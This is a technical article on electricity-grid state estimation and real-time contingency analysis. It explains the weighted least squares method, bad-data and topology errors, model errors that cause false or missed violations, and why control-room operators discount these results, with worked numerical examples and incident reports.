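# Operator Distrust of Real-Time Contingency Analysis and State Estimation

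## What state estimation and contingency analysis tell an operator

State estimation and real-time contingency analysis are computer programs that run around the clock in the control rooms of high-voltage electricity grids. The state estimator calculates the current voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, transformers and generators meet) and the current flow of power on every line. Real-time contingency analysis, or RTCA, starts from that estimate and calculates what would happen if the grid lost one of its parts. With both, operators can correct a dangerous condition before anything fails. But they have to believe the results and act on them, and at times they have discounted, ignored or worked around them, often after a run of false warnings.

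The programs exist because one failure on a large grid can cause others. When a line trips, its flow moves at once to other lines, which may overload and trip in turn. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the cascade hit an area with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of load, and parts of the United States were without power for four days. Operating standards introduced after the blackout now require control rooms to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes.

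### From the substation to the screen

Inside a substation, instruments measure voltages and power flows, and contacts on each circuit breaker show whether it is open or closed. A small on-site computer, called a remote terminal unit, transmits these readings to the control centre. There, a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers the readings and sends commands back. Control centres also exchange readings with their neighbours over a dedicated protocol, which is listed among the definitions in *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards. EMS stands for energy management system, the whole suite of telemetry, alarm and analysis programs. Even a small or mid-sized transmission company collects thousands of measurements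 every few seconds, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a US national laboratory's review of control room practice.

The topology processor uses the readings first, converting breaker and switch positions into a map of what connects to what. Two sections of busbar in one substation, for instance, count as a single bus while the breaker between them is closed, and as two buses once it opens. An error in the map distorts all later results, since a line wrongly shown in service will get a share of the calculated flow.

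The state estimator then fits the network model to the measurements. There are more measurements than unknowns and they never agree exactly, so the program looks for the set of voltages that comes closest to all of them together. In the standard method, weighted least squares, it picks the state *x* (the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus) that minimises

J(x) = Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(x)]² / σᵢ²

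where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the reading that the meter would give if the grid were in state *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's expected error. Accurate meters therefore count for more. Suppose two meters on one short line read 100 MW and 104 MW. If they are equally accurate, the best estimate is 102 MW. If the first has half the expected error of the second, its reading gets four times the weight and the estimate moves to 100.8 MW.

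The state estimator's output covers every bus and line in the model, including those with no working meter. NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) describes its purpose as giving other programs "a consistent base case of Real-time system conditions". The estimator sometimes fails to converge, or converges on a wrong answer, because of problems ranging from dead data links to model errors.

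RTCA then removes one element from the model, solves the power flow (the equations that give every voltage and flow for a stated pattern of generation and load), compares the results with equipment limits, and restores the element before moving to the next. Each simulated loss is called a contingency. Anderson and colleagues report that the list in practice includes equipment above 99 kilovolts (kV) and generators of at least 50 MW, plus credible double losses such as two lines on the same tower. For the western North American grid, a run can include more than 9,000 cases. Most utilities start a run every five minutes, well within the 30-minute rule, so that if one fails, staff have time to repair the model and try again. A result on the screen may therefore describe the grid as it was several minutes earlier.

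The operator gets a list of contingencies, alongside maps, diagrams and the alarm log. A typical row gives the contingency, the element that would breach its limit, and the size of the breach. In the software that Anderson and colleagues describe, a contingency is "harmful" if it would load an element beyond 100% of its rating or push a voltage outside its limits, and "potentially harmful" if the loading would reach 95%. The display shows the harmful contingencies.

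Contingency analysis produces no usable numbers for some cases. An unsolved contingency may mean that the grid would have no stable state after the equipment loss and its voltage would collapse, or only that the calculation failed. Both get the same label, so the operator usually phones an engineer to find out which it is.

### N-1 security

A grid is N-1 secure if it can lose any single element without breaching limits or starting a cascade. For example, three equal parallel lines might connect a group of power stations to a city, each rated at 100 MW and carrying 80 MW. All the meter readings are normal. But if one line trips, the other two must share the 240 MW and carry 120 MW each, which is 20% over their rating. RTCA therefore reports a post-contingency violation, such as line 2 at 120% of its rating after the loss of line 1. No line is over its limit at the moment, and none will be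 unless a line trips or the transfer grows.

By the same arithmetic, each of *n* equal lines can safely carry at most (n − 1)/n of its rating. For three lines that is about 67 MW each, or 200 MW in all, so the operator in the example would have to take 40 MW off the lines to make the grid secure. With two lines the safe level drops to half the rating, so taking a line out for maintenance can turn a secure flow into a violation.

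Operators can check some RTCA results with mental arithmetic. Anderson and colleagues describe a training simulator case in which one of three lines between Seattle and Renton is out of service and the other two are near 70% of their limits. An experienced operator adds the two figures and expects the remaining line to reach 140% if either trips. RTCA gives 134.8%, probably because some of the flow takes other paths through the meshed network. The two answers are close enough for the operator to act. If RTCA had shown 90%, the operator would have had good reason to question the model. Operators can't do this check for a contingency that involves voltage, or a dozen lines in an unusual arrangement, so they depend much more on the software.

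A post-contingency violation is a problem that would occur only after a particular outage, and that outage usually does not happen. Many violations also clear by themselves as load and generation shift. An operator who acts on a violation therefore seldom finds out whether it was real, and ignoring one seldom has consequences, so true and false violations can look alike to the operator for a very long time.

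### Who acts, and what it costs

In North America, transmission operators and reliability coordinators both act on these results. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations in its own area; Anderson and colleagues count 180 of them. Eighteen reliability coordinators oversee them, each with the highest operating authority over a wide region and the power to direct the transmission operators within it. Both run RTCA, each on its own model, so their results for the same line can differ at the same moment. The control-room staff are mostly not engineers. In the United States they generally come from line crews, substations or the reactor and power rooms of naval vessels, and they call on operations engineers when a result needs study.

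Operators first try remedies that cost the company nothing, such as switching in a capacitor to raise a voltage, changing a generator's voltage setting or switching a line. Next they try redispatch, turning some generators down and others up, which departs from the cheapest pattern. In the three-line example, plants on the city's side would have to supply 40 MW more. If their power costs $30 per megawatt-hour more than the power it replaces, the remedy costs $1,200 an hour for as long as the condition lasts. The last resort is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. Some limits protect a whole region from instability or cascading outages. When flows exceed one of those limits, operators generally have 15 minutes to get back under it, shedding load if nothing else works.

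A reliability coordinator can also refuse or postpone a planned outage if the remaining grid would be insecure. Customers don't notice, but a crew may have travelled to a remote substation for nothing, and several companies have to agree on a new date for the repair. Because responses like these are disruptive, an operator has a fair reason to ask whether a violation is real before acting on it.

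### Acting before and acting after

The operator of the three lines has two legitimate choices. One is pre-contingency action, which means moving the 40 MW now and paying for it, although all three lines will probably stay in service. The other is to work out the redispatch in advance and carry it out only if a line trips. NERC's guidance leaves room for both by referring to steps "taken (or planned to be taken)".

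The choice between them depends on whether the lines can carry the overload long enough for the operator to redispatch. Conductors heat up gradually, so many lines have an emergency rating above their normal one that applies for a limited time. If each line in the example could carry 125 MW for half an hour, and the redispatch took fifteen minutes, waiting would be reasonable. If the emergency rating were 110 MW, the operator would have to act at once.

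Voltage can fall too quickly for an operator to carry out a plan. After an operator opened a line for a planned outage, the voltage at one 500 kV substation fell from about normal to 28% of normal in 344 milliseconds, according to *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a report written with NERC by WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid.

For such cases companies install a remedial action scheme (RAS), which trips generation or load automatically when set conditions occur. PacifiCorp, the transmission operator in the Wyoming case, had one that tripped wind farms when a 500 kV line was lost. The manual alternative is to reduce the wind farms' output beforehand. That same morning the reliability coordinator had studied a pair of overlapping outages and concluded that about 820 MW of the 3,300 MW of wind power would have to be cut in advance. An automatic scheme avoids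 that loss of output on days when no line trips, provided that it is switched on and everyone's software models it correctly.

Inaction is therefore weak evidence of disbelief, because an operator who sees a violation and does nothing may have a sound plan to deal with it if the contingency occurs.

### Four situations that go by the name of distrust

There are at least four reasons a control room might fail to act on a problem that its tools could have caught, and the Wyoming disturbance included an example of each. People tend to attribute such failures to operators' distrust of the tools.

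An operator may have no result to distrust because the estimator did not converge, a data link failed, or the software was down. NERC counted 103 reported losses of state estimation or RTCA from 2018 to 2020, 47% of all reported EMS failures. After the Wyoming cascade, the reliability coordinator's estimator failed to converge for 32 minutes, and RTCA did not run.

An operator may miss a result because they are busy, the display is closed or no alarm draws attention to it. PacifiCorp's RTCA had calculated a voltage of 450 kV at a crucial 500 kV bus, low enough to count as a violation, but nobody had ever enabled the alarm for it. The company found the figure only when it reviewed the solution after the event.

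An operator may also discount a result, meaning they read it, judge it false or unimportant, and don't take the action it would otherwise have prompted. The reliability coordinator's screens showed low voltages and unsolved contingencies shortly before the line opened. About 64 unsolved contingencies had appeared in the same area over the previous two months, and offline studies (power-flow studies that engineers run outside the automatic cycle) had found no real problem behind them. WECC concludes that this history, together with poor visibility of the RAS, lowered the coordinator's confidence in what it was seeing.

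Finally, the operator may have believed a wrong result. In PacifiCorp's model, 43% of the generators lacked proper limits on how much reactive power (the component of power that holds voltage up) they could supply, so the calculation showed the grid as healthier than it was. The operators saw no violations on the screen and went ahead, so more trust in the result would not have helped them.

The evidence in the later sections falls under these four headings. Only discounting a result the operator has seen is distrust in the strict sense, and only that case involves the tool's reputation. A missing result calls for repairs and backups, an unread one for better displays or more staff, and a wrong one for a better model.

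Operators are right to discount a result when the violation it reports is false, and the overseers of the grid expect some of this. In *Real-time Assessments*, a presentation on a joint review by federal and NERC staff, Calhoun and Thiry (2021) ask control rooms at what point they can no longer rely on the state estimator's solution and have to turn to an alternative. Judging that point well is part of an operator's job.

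These situations are hard to tell apart from outside. When a log shows a violation and no response, the operator may never have looked, may have looked and disbelieved it, or may have believed it and had a plan ready. Usually only the operator's own account, or a recording of control room conversations at the time, can show which happened.

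## Why a state estimator fails to solve or solves wrongly

RTCA starts from the state estimator's solution, so a fault in the estimate either stops contingency analysis or carries over into its results. In a foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024), the power engineer Anjan Bose recalls that engineers in the 1960s fed live measurements into an ordinary power flow, but small errors in the readings kept it from converging. Bose credits Fred Schweppe of MIT with the idea behind the state estimator, which looks for the best fit to the measurements instead. This made the problem solvable in principle, but estimators still fail to solve, and they also produce wrong answers without any sign of failure.

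### How the program reaches an estimate

If every meter measures the same quantity, the weighted least squares estimate is a weighted average and can be computed in one step. On a real grid, power flows depend on the sines and cosines of voltage angles, so the program has to start from a guess and improve it over several steps.

Suppose a line carries 200 sin δ MW, where δ is the voltage angle difference between its ends, and a meter reads 100 MW. The program starts at δ = 0, where the modeled flow is zero and rises at 200 MW per radian. To reach 100 MW, it moves half a radian, to 28.6°. The modeled flow there is 95.9 MW, so the program recalculates the slope and takes a second step, to 29.99°. The third step, to 30.00°, is so small that the program stops.

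For a whole grid, each step solves the equation

(HᵀR⁻¹H) Δx = HᵀR⁻¹ [z − h(x)]

where z holds the measurements, h(x) the model's values for them at the current guess x, H the slopes (how much each value would change with each voltage and angle), and R the variances σ² of the meters. The program adds the correction Δx to the guess and repeats until every correction is smaller than a set tolerance. If the corrections don't shrink within the permitted number of rounds, the program gives up and the operator gets no new estimate.

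The equation has a unique answer only if the grid is observable, which means it has enough measurements in the right places to determine every unknown. A grid with N buses has 2N − 1 unknowns, according to *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026). These are the voltage magnitude and angle at each bus, except for one angle that serves as the reference. A 118-bus test grid therefore has 235 unknowns. Redundancy is the ratio of measurements to unknowns. A high overall ratio can hide a local shortage, because extra meters in the north don't make up for missing ones at a southern substation. Support staff fill such gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are typical or past values entered as if they were current readings.

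### Tests for bad measurements

Redundancy also makes it possible to catch a faulty meter. Suppose that three meters measure the same flow, each with a standard deviation of 2 MW, and read 100, 102 and 60 MW. The least squares estimate is their average, 87.3 MW, which is far from all three. The misfit, meaning the sum J(x) that least squares minimises, is

(12.7² + 14.7² + 27.3²) / 2² ≈ 281

If meter errors are random and normally distributed with the assumed variances, the misfit follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, for m measurements and n unknowns. Here m − n = 3 − 1 = 2, so the misfit should stay below 5.99 in 95% of cases. A misfit of 281 means that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty meter.

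The software finds it with the largest normalised residual test, which divides each residual (the reading minus the estimate) by the spread that residual would have if all the meters were sound. That spread is smaller than the meter's own error because each reading pulls the estimate towards itself. Here the spread is 1.63 MW, and the normalised residuals are 7.8, 9.0 and 16.7 in size. The usual limit is about 3, so the residuals of the two good meters exceed it too. The software therefore removes only the worst reading, the 60, and estimates again, which gives 101 MW with a misfit of 0.5.

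With fewer good meters the same procedure does much worse. In the following cases the true flow is always about 101 MW.

| Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Misfit | 95% threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 60 | 87.3 | 281 | 5.99 | The software removes the 60 and gets 101 |
| 100, 60 | 80 | 200 | 3.84 | The software detects an error but cannot tell which meter is at fault |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | none | The software accepts the wrong value |
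| 100, 60, 62 | 74 | 254 | 5.99 | The software removes the 100 and accepts 61 |

Engineers call a lone reading like the 60 in the third case a critical measurement. Without it the flow would be unobservable, so the estimate has to match it exactly and the residual is zero however wrong the meter is. In the last case, two wrong readings are consistent with each other, so the test removes the only correct reading. The misfit then falls to 0.5, the same value as when the software found the right answer, so an operator who looked only at the misfit could not tell the two solutions apart.

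### Good measurements on a wrong map

In a 1975 comparison of bad-data tests on a 25-bus network, Handschin and colleagues divided state estimation into four operations: hypothesising the network structure, estimating the state, detecting bad data and identifying it. The topology processor supplies the structure. If that structure is wrong, accurate measurements conflict with it and the tests may reject them.

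*Power system network topology error detection* lists the main kinds of topology error. The model may include a line that is out of service, omit one that is in service, or incorrectly join or split a substation's busbars. A single wrong breaker position can cause a busbar error.

*Robust Topology Error Identification*, a thesis chapter from Virginia Tech, illustrates the effect with a single bus. At this bus, 3.4 units of power enter and three lines carry away 1.6, 2.6 and −0.8, where the minus sign means that power flows in on that line. These flows balance. If the status data wrongly show the second line as open, the model has 3.4 entering and only 0.8 leaving, so the accurate meter readings for the injection and the other two lines are all inconsistent with it. Their residuals are also consistent with one another, like the 60 and the 62 in the table.

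Most methods of finding topology errors start from the residuals. When large residuals cluster around one bus or line, staff suspect its status. The thesis chapter warns that this may fail when many residuals conform with one another. It proposes first estimating the flow on every line, including those marked open, using little more than the rule that power into a bus equals power out. If the estimated flow on a line is clearly above zero, the line must be in service. The method needs about 1.5 times as many unknowns as ordinary estimation, which cuts redundancy by about a third, and some companies have few meters to spare. It would also have trouble with a line that is in service but carries almost no power.

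A wrong line status distorts estimates beyond that line. In simulations reported in *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024), just a few topology errors made weighted least squares estimates of voltage and angle significantly wrong across the network.

Wrong line data have a similar effect. The estimator normally assumes that the network's parameters are correct (Zhu and Abur, 2006, *Identification of Network Parameter Errors*), so a wrong impedance in the database shows up as a disagreement among the meters. Many such errors lie outside the company's own territory, where it depends on other companies for both model and data. *State estimation issues*, an older report from EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, calls an inadequate external model the largest single source of error in state estimation. Readings that pass through several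 control centres also arrive at different times, so the estimator may combine a flow from before a change with a voltage from after it.

### Why the iterations do not settle

A wrong status can also leave the equations without a good solution. Suppose two lines like the one above run side by side, each able to carry up to 200 MW, and an accurate meter reads 210 MW for the pair. With both lines in the model, an angle of about 32° explains the reading. If the status data wrongly show one line open, no angle can explain it, because the remaining line cannot carry more than 200 MW. Starting from zero, the program computes angles of 60°, 81°, 104°, 86° and 124°, and never settles. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, outdated line status of this kind kept the estimator at MISO, the Midwest's reliability coordinator, from solving correctly.

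A poor starting guess can also lead the estimator to a wrong solution. For the single line with a reading of 100 MW, a start at 85° sends the first step to −241°, and the program then settles at −210°. The formula gives 100 MW there as well, so the misfit is zero, but −210° is equivalent to 150°, and the grid could not run stably with the two ends of the line that far apart. Estimators usually start from the previous solution, which is a good guess on a quiet day but a poor one just after a large disturbance. The alternative is a flat start, with all voltages at their nominal value and all angles at zero. Vinnakota and Nuthalapati list an enforced flat start and an automatic rerun after a failure to converge among the features that the Canadian utility BC Hydro added to its estimator.

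NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes several companies whose state estimators stopped converging after neighbours changed their networks. The companies had not updated their models, so correct readings from the neighbouring grids no longer matched them. The readings were flagged as good quality, which made the fault harder to find. The companies had extended their models to see the effect of outages on neighbouring grids. NERC accepts this purpose but notes that each extension adds data points and topology that can be wrong. It recommends modelling an external area either in adequate detail or with very little telemetry.

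A data link can do more harm by delivering wrong data than by failing outright. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company with two sets of servers for exchanging data with its neighbours. The software flagged the primary set as suspect and switched to the backup. A corrupted database there had shifted the index of every point, so values arrived under the wrong names. Hundreds of external devices appeared to change position, then changed back when the software returned to the primary set. In the model, two areas separated from the rest of the grid. The estimator's solution became invalid, and RTCA went down too. The transmission equipment was unaffected, and the operators' direct readings and controls still worked. The company never found out how the database had become corrupted.

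When readings stop arriving, the usual stopgap is to keep using the last ones. Yildiz, Abur and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Network-Assisted Methods for Resolving State Estimator Divergence*, tested this on a simulated 300-bus grid. After the load had changed by 1% since the frozen readings, the misfit was 276, compared with 13 when a trained model filled the gaps. A misfit that large can make the bad-data tests reject sound meters. After a 10% change, which is ordinary over a morning, the estimator diverged. If the stale values are discarded instead and too few measurements remain, the equation for Δx is close to having many solutions, so small errors in the readings produce very large corrections.

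### Repairs that can make the solution less true

Support staff have little time to find out why a state estimator failed. Vinnakota and Nuthalapati write that a single failed run now brings in the round-the-clock support team, and that control centres try to keep any estimator outage under 20 minutes because a longer one could become a compliance problem and might stop the electricity market's calculations. Staff therefore often look first for a change that gets the program to solve. NERC lists the changes that worked in the 2018 cases, most of which can also hide a real condition.

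Removing the measurements around a problem area lets the estimator solve for the rest of the grid. But it lowers redundancy in that area, so a measurement that could be checked against another may become critical, with nothing left to check it against. If the removed measurements were correct and the network model was wrong, the estimate will match the wrong model.

Lowering a meter's weight is a gentler adjustment. In the three-meter example, raising the assumed error of the 60 MW meter from 2 to 20 MW moves the estimate to 100.8 MW and cuts the misfit to 4.7, which is within the threshold. This is a good repair if the meter is faulty, but it conceals a real drop to 60 MW if the other two readings are frozen. Applying the larger error to all three meters is worse, because the misfit falls to 2.8 and passes the test while the estimate stays at 87.3 MW. Loosening the convergence tolerance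 has a similar effect, because the program then accepts an estimate that is still changing between iterations. Staff can also set bounds that discard absurd values, but in a severe disturbance these may discard true readings.

In the 2020 case, staff switched off the updates from certain neighbouring companies and manually set those companies' devices to closed in the model, which removed the false islands. But until someone removes such an override, the model will still show a neighbour's breaker as closed if it opens.

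Some companies can freeze external data and go back to the last good solution. This gives RTCA a consistent starting point within minutes, but if a line has tripped since then, RTCA tests the loss of further lines on a model that still shows the tripped line in service. The saved case is safest in the hour after the estimator fails on a quiet grid and most misleading after a disturbance, when the estimator is also most likely to fail.

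Saved cases also help staff find out why an estimator failed. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes an incident in which a company's estimator failed to solve for 37 minutes, making RTCA unavailable. Operators could still see their measurements and shed load if necessary, and the reliability coordinator's own estimator kept solving. But the company's estimator had not been saving cases periodically, so staff had nothing to rerun and never determined the root cause. The company afterwards made the program save cases automatically and more often, wrote a troubleshooting guide for its operators and gave them refresher training. NERC recommends saving the failed cases too, because they contain the fault.

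### Recent methods

Much recent research tries to correct the network map or the data before the estimator fails. Trying every combination of breaker positions in an area that fails to solve is manageable only when there are few breakers. Yildiz and colleagues note that five breakers leave 31 alternatives to the recorded combination, but the number roughly doubles with each further breaker and passes a million at 20. They trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from a grid's layout as well as its readings, to predict the positions from voltages, injections and flows. A conventional method then checks and corrects the prediction. On a 30-bus test grid with five breakers, the neural network identified every position correctly, including in combinations that were not in its training data.

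A perfect score on five breakers is encouraging, but the training and test data came from the same kind of power-flow simulation. Simulated errors are usually simpler than those in a control room, which has to deal with wrong impedances, late readings and several faults at once. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025), for instance, creates its measurements by adding normally distributed noise to power-flow results, and its random topology errors by changing the status of two lines.

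Robust estimators limit the influence of readings that fit badly. The simplest minimises the sum of the absolute differences between readings and estimates, instead of the sum of their squares. When several meters measure the same flow, this gives the median. With readings of 100, 102 and 60 MW, the estimate is 100 MW, and no separate test for bad data is necessary. With readings of 100, 60 and 62 MW, it is 62 MW, because the bad readings are the majority. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Its robust estimator had almost no error when there were few topology errors, but as topology errors increased, inaccuracy gradually spread to more buses.

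Estimators that learn from data may tolerate more bad data. In *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025), doubling the share of grossly wrong measurements from 15% to 30% made very little difference to two trained methods. The paper also simulates failed remote terminal units by setting every measurement at 15% of the buses to zero. It treats this as a different problem from missing data, because a false zero adds a badly corrupted constraint instead of only removing one.

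Phasor measurement units (PMUs) remove some of the difficulty. They measure the angle of a voltage or current as well as its size, and synchronise their readings by GPS, as *Power System Steady-State Estimation Revisited* (2025) explains. If the estimator uses only these readings, its equations are linear. It can then solve them in one step without a starting guess, so it cannot drift away from the solution as in the examples above. But Bose points out that this works only for the parts of a grid that PMUs make observable, and that combining it with the older kind of estimator is still difficult. It also depends on a correct map of the grid.

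*Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) uses a trained model to estimate the state of grids with too few PMUs. It tests the estimates by removing the five most heavily loaded lines from a 118-bus grid, and then one or two lines from a 2,000-bus model of Texas. The estimates remained reasonable without retraining, though errors were larger with two lines out than with one.

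*GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli et al., 2026), a project of IBM Research, the utility Hydro-Québec and several universities, reports that its neural solver handles noisy measurements and inaccurate grid data better than weighted least squares. It also reports that the solver always returns a high-quality estimate, even where least squares fails to converge. That would end the loss of RTCA through non-convergence, but it would also remove a warning, since a failure to converge alerts the control room to a fault in the data or the model. The paper notes that neural solvers can degrade substantially when load, topology or measurements move outside the range of their training, so a control room that used one would need another way to check its estimates.

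### From the calculation to the operator

Calculation can show that an estimate may be wrong even when it fits the measurements closely, but how operators react to such errors is a separate question. Repeated failures might lead an operator to doubt the next good solution. They might equally have little effect if support staff deal with most of them before the operator needs a result.

Operators have also had reasons to avoid the estimator that were unrelated to its accuracy. Vinnakota and Nuthalapati recall that in the early 1980s operators hesitated to run it because it slowed the live displays by taking computing power from them. NERC's three accounts of failed estimators, from 2015, 2018 and 2020, record whom the companies notified and what they repaired, but not whether the operators believed the first solution after the failure.

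## How contingency analysis produces false violations and misses real ones

Besides the state estimate, RTCA needs a rating for every line and transformer, a definition of what each contingency disconnects, a description of the automatic schemes, and assumptions about how generators and neighbouring grids would respond. The state estimator does not use the ratings, definitions or schemes, so its estimate can match every meter even when they are wrong. An error in any of these inputs may produce a nuisance violation or hide a real one, depending on its direction.

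### One wrong number on three parallel lines

Suppose the three equal lines from the earlier example carry 180 MW between them, or 60 MW each, and each can carry 100 MW. If line 1 trips, lines 2 and 3 take 90 MW each and stay within their limits. But the company put heavier conductors on line 2 last year, which raised its rating from 80 to 100 MW, and nobody updated the database. RTCA divides 90 by 80 and reports line 2 at 112.5% after the loss of line 1. An operator who believes this will cut the total flow on the three lines by 20 MW, so that line 2 would carry only 80 MW if line 1 tripped. At the earlier price difference of $30 per megawatt-hour, this unnecessary cut costs the company $600 an hour.

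The opposite error, a rating that is too high, is more dangerous. If line 2 can carry only 80 MW, perhaps because a crew installed a smaller switch at one end, and the database still lists 100 MW, RTCA calculates a loading of 90% for the loss of line 1. That is too low to count even as "potentially harmful" in the software that Anderson and colleagues describe. But if line 1 trips, line 2 will be 12.5% over its actual rating, and if line 2 then trips too, line 3 will have to carry all 180 MW.

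A false violation gives operators something to investigate. For example, if line 2 appears overloaded after the loss of line 1 and again after the loss of line 3, while all the flows agree with the meters, the first thing to check is line 2's rating. A missed violation doesn't appear on the screen, and staff usually find it only in an audit or after an outage. The model errors operators notice are therefore mostly those that produce false violations, so their experience is a poor guide to how many real violations the same model misses.

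A rating can be wrong even if it was entered correctly. Conductors can carry more power on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, but Anderson and colleagues point out that RTCA only checks against preset limits and cannot recalculate them as conditions change. A fixed summer rating can therefore cause nuisance violations in January.

Other errors in the model have similar effects. The table shows the loading of line 2 after line 1 is lost, with 180 MW on the three lines in every case.

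| Error in the model | Reported loading | True loading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of line 2 entered as 80 MW instead of 100 | 112.5% | 90% | Nuisance violation |
| Rating of line 2 entered as 100 MW instead of 80 | 90% | 112.5% | Missed violation |
| Reactance of line 2 entered at half its true value | 120% | 90% | Nuisance violation |
| Contingency opens line 1 only, but the real breakers also disconnect line 3 | 90% | 180% | Missed violation |
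| Contingency opens lines 1 and 3, but a new breaker now separates them | 180% | 90% | Nuisance violation |
| A neighbour owns line 3, and the model replaces it with a fixed flow of 60 MW | 120% | 90% | Nuisance violation |

### Wrong impedances

Power divides among parallel lines in inverse proportion to their reactance, the part of the impedance that matters most on high-voltage lines. Because the model has line 2 at half its true reactance, it shows line 2 carrying twice the flow of line 3. After the loss of line 1, RTCA therefore predicts 120 MW on line 2 and only 60 MW on line 3, which overstates the flow on line 2 and understates it on line 3. If line 3 could carry only 80 MW, RTCA would show it at 75% of its limit when the true loading was 112.5%.

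Staff can often catch a wrong impedance before they simulate any outage, because the model will show line 2 carrying 90 of the 180 MW while the line's meter reads 60. ISO-NE's *CROP.34007 Contingency Analysis* (2024), a control room procedure from the New England grid operator, makes the first step in studying a contingency a check that RTCA's flow before the outage agrees with the state estimator and the meter. This check would not catch a wrong rating.

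The inquiry into the September 2011 blackout in the American Southwest found that the reliability coordinator's model had the wrong impedance for a set of transformers at the Coachella Valley substation in southern California. These transformers tripped early in the cascade. Their impedance was 0.05 per unit (a fraction of a standard base value) in the real-time model and 0.1 in the planning model. The discrepancy changed the calculated loading on the transformers by about 16%.

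The factor-of-two error had only a modest effect because a transformer is just one part of the path the power takes. If the rest of the path had a reactance of 0.26, for instance, and the angle across the whole path stayed the same, halving the transformer's 0.1 would cut the total from 0.36 to 0.31 and raise the flow by 16%. At Coachella Valley, 16% of a transformer's emergency rating of 165 megavolt-amperes (MVA) was 26 MVA, slightly more than the 25.5 MVA between that rating and the 190.5 MVA at which the protection would trip it. The investigators had not compared the two models systematically, and this discrepancy made them doubt the other values too.

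### Contingencies that do not match the breakers

When a fault occurs, relays open the circuit breakers around it and cut power to everything between them, which may be one line, or a line together with a transformer or a second line. Anderson and colleagues therefore say that a contingency should be defined by the breakers that would open. If the definition removes only one line from the model, RTCA may test an outage that could never happen on its own. Lines with several terminals are a common source of trouble, and ISO-NE tells its operators to look up the definition whenever they study a 115 kV line with more than three terminals.

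RTCA can also miss a violation because a correctly defined contingency is inactive. In New England, busbar faults, breakers that fail to open, and simultaneous losses of two circuits may stay inactive unless studies have found them harmful, which keeps many unlikely cases off the list. If an unusual combination of outages makes an inactive contingency dangerous, RTCA cannot warn of it unless someone foresees the danger and activates it. Staff also have to copy each change to a second real-time program, which would otherwise test a different list.

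A nuisance violation can also keep the alarm from sounding for a real one. New England's RTCA sounds an alarm when it first calculates that a contingency would load an element beyond 90% of its long-time emergency rating, and the alarm can't sound again until the calculated flow has dropped back below that threshold. If a wrong rating has already triggered the alarm, the calculated flow can grow into a real overload without triggering it again, at least until it reaches the separate alarm for the short-time rating.

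### Equipment that acts after the outage

With 240 MW on the three lines, losing one loads the other two to 120% of their ratings. Suppose a remedial action scheme (RAS) then trips 40 MW of generation, which brings each remaining line down to its 100 MW rating. If the model omits the scheme, RTCA reports a 20% overload that the scheme would remove. If the model includes the scheme but someone has switched it off at the substation, RTCA reports 100% when the actual loading would be 120%. WECC lists differing assumptions about a single RAS among the contributors to the 2025 Wyoming disturbance.

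RTCA may omit a scheme that is in the model and switched on, because it calculates only the state in which the grid settles after an outage. Anderson and colleagues explain that some schemes act when voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. If the voltage would dip for long enough to trigger such a scheme and then settle above the threshold, RTCA leaves the scheme out.

The timing of voltage controls can also cause both kinds of error. Generators adjust their reactive output within seconds, while transformer taps and capacitors may take more than a minute. An analysis that assumes all of them have responded can miss a dangerously low voltage in the first minute, and one that leaves out the slower devices can report a violation that would soon clear by itself. ISO-NE runs both kinds of analysis: its RTCA models the grid after all these devices have responded, and a second program models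 it after only the generators have. If the second program shows a voltage below 90% of normal, operators must act before the outage occurs, even if RTCA shows no violation.

RTCA also generally models equipment as still in service even if the first outage would cause it to trip. In the example with the missed violation, a corrected database would show line 2 at 112.5%, which looks like a mild overload. If relays would trip line 2 at that level, line 3 would then carry 180 MW, but RTCA does not calculate this. It also does not check whether the grid would survive the swings on the way to its new state. After the loss of a large generator or an important tie line, oscillations can trip further units. To study these effects, engineers need a transient stability program, which simulates the grid through time. Anderson and colleagues add that such a program can settle some contingencies that cause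 false alarms in RTCA.

### The two meanings of an unsolved contingency

An unsolved contingency can be a true warning of collapse or only a failed calculation, and a small example shows the difference. A source holds its voltage E at 1.0 per unit and feeds a load over two parallel lines, each with a reactance of 0.4. The load has unity power factor, which means that it draws no reactive power. If δ is the voltage angle between source and load, V the voltage at the load and X the combined reactance of the lines, the power delivered is

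P = (EV/X) sin δ

Because the load draws no reactive power, V = E cos δ. Putting this into the first equation gives

P = (E²/2X) sin 2δ

A sine cannot exceed 1, so the maximum load is E²/(2X). Two lines in parallel have a combined reactance of 0.2, so the maximum is 2.5. With one line, the reactance is 0.4 and the maximum is 1.25.

| Load | Voltage with both lines | Voltage with one line | If RTCA fails to solve the loss of a line |
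|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.983 | 0.920 | The failure is numerical |
| 1.1 | 0.974 | 0.859 | The failure is numerical, but the voltage would be low |
| 1.5 | 0.949 | none | The failure is a true warning of collapse |

At a load of 1.5, the grid runs normally at 95% of nominal voltage with both lines in service. After it loses one line, no voltage satisfies the equations, so a better solver would fail too. The real voltage would collapse unless something disconnected load.

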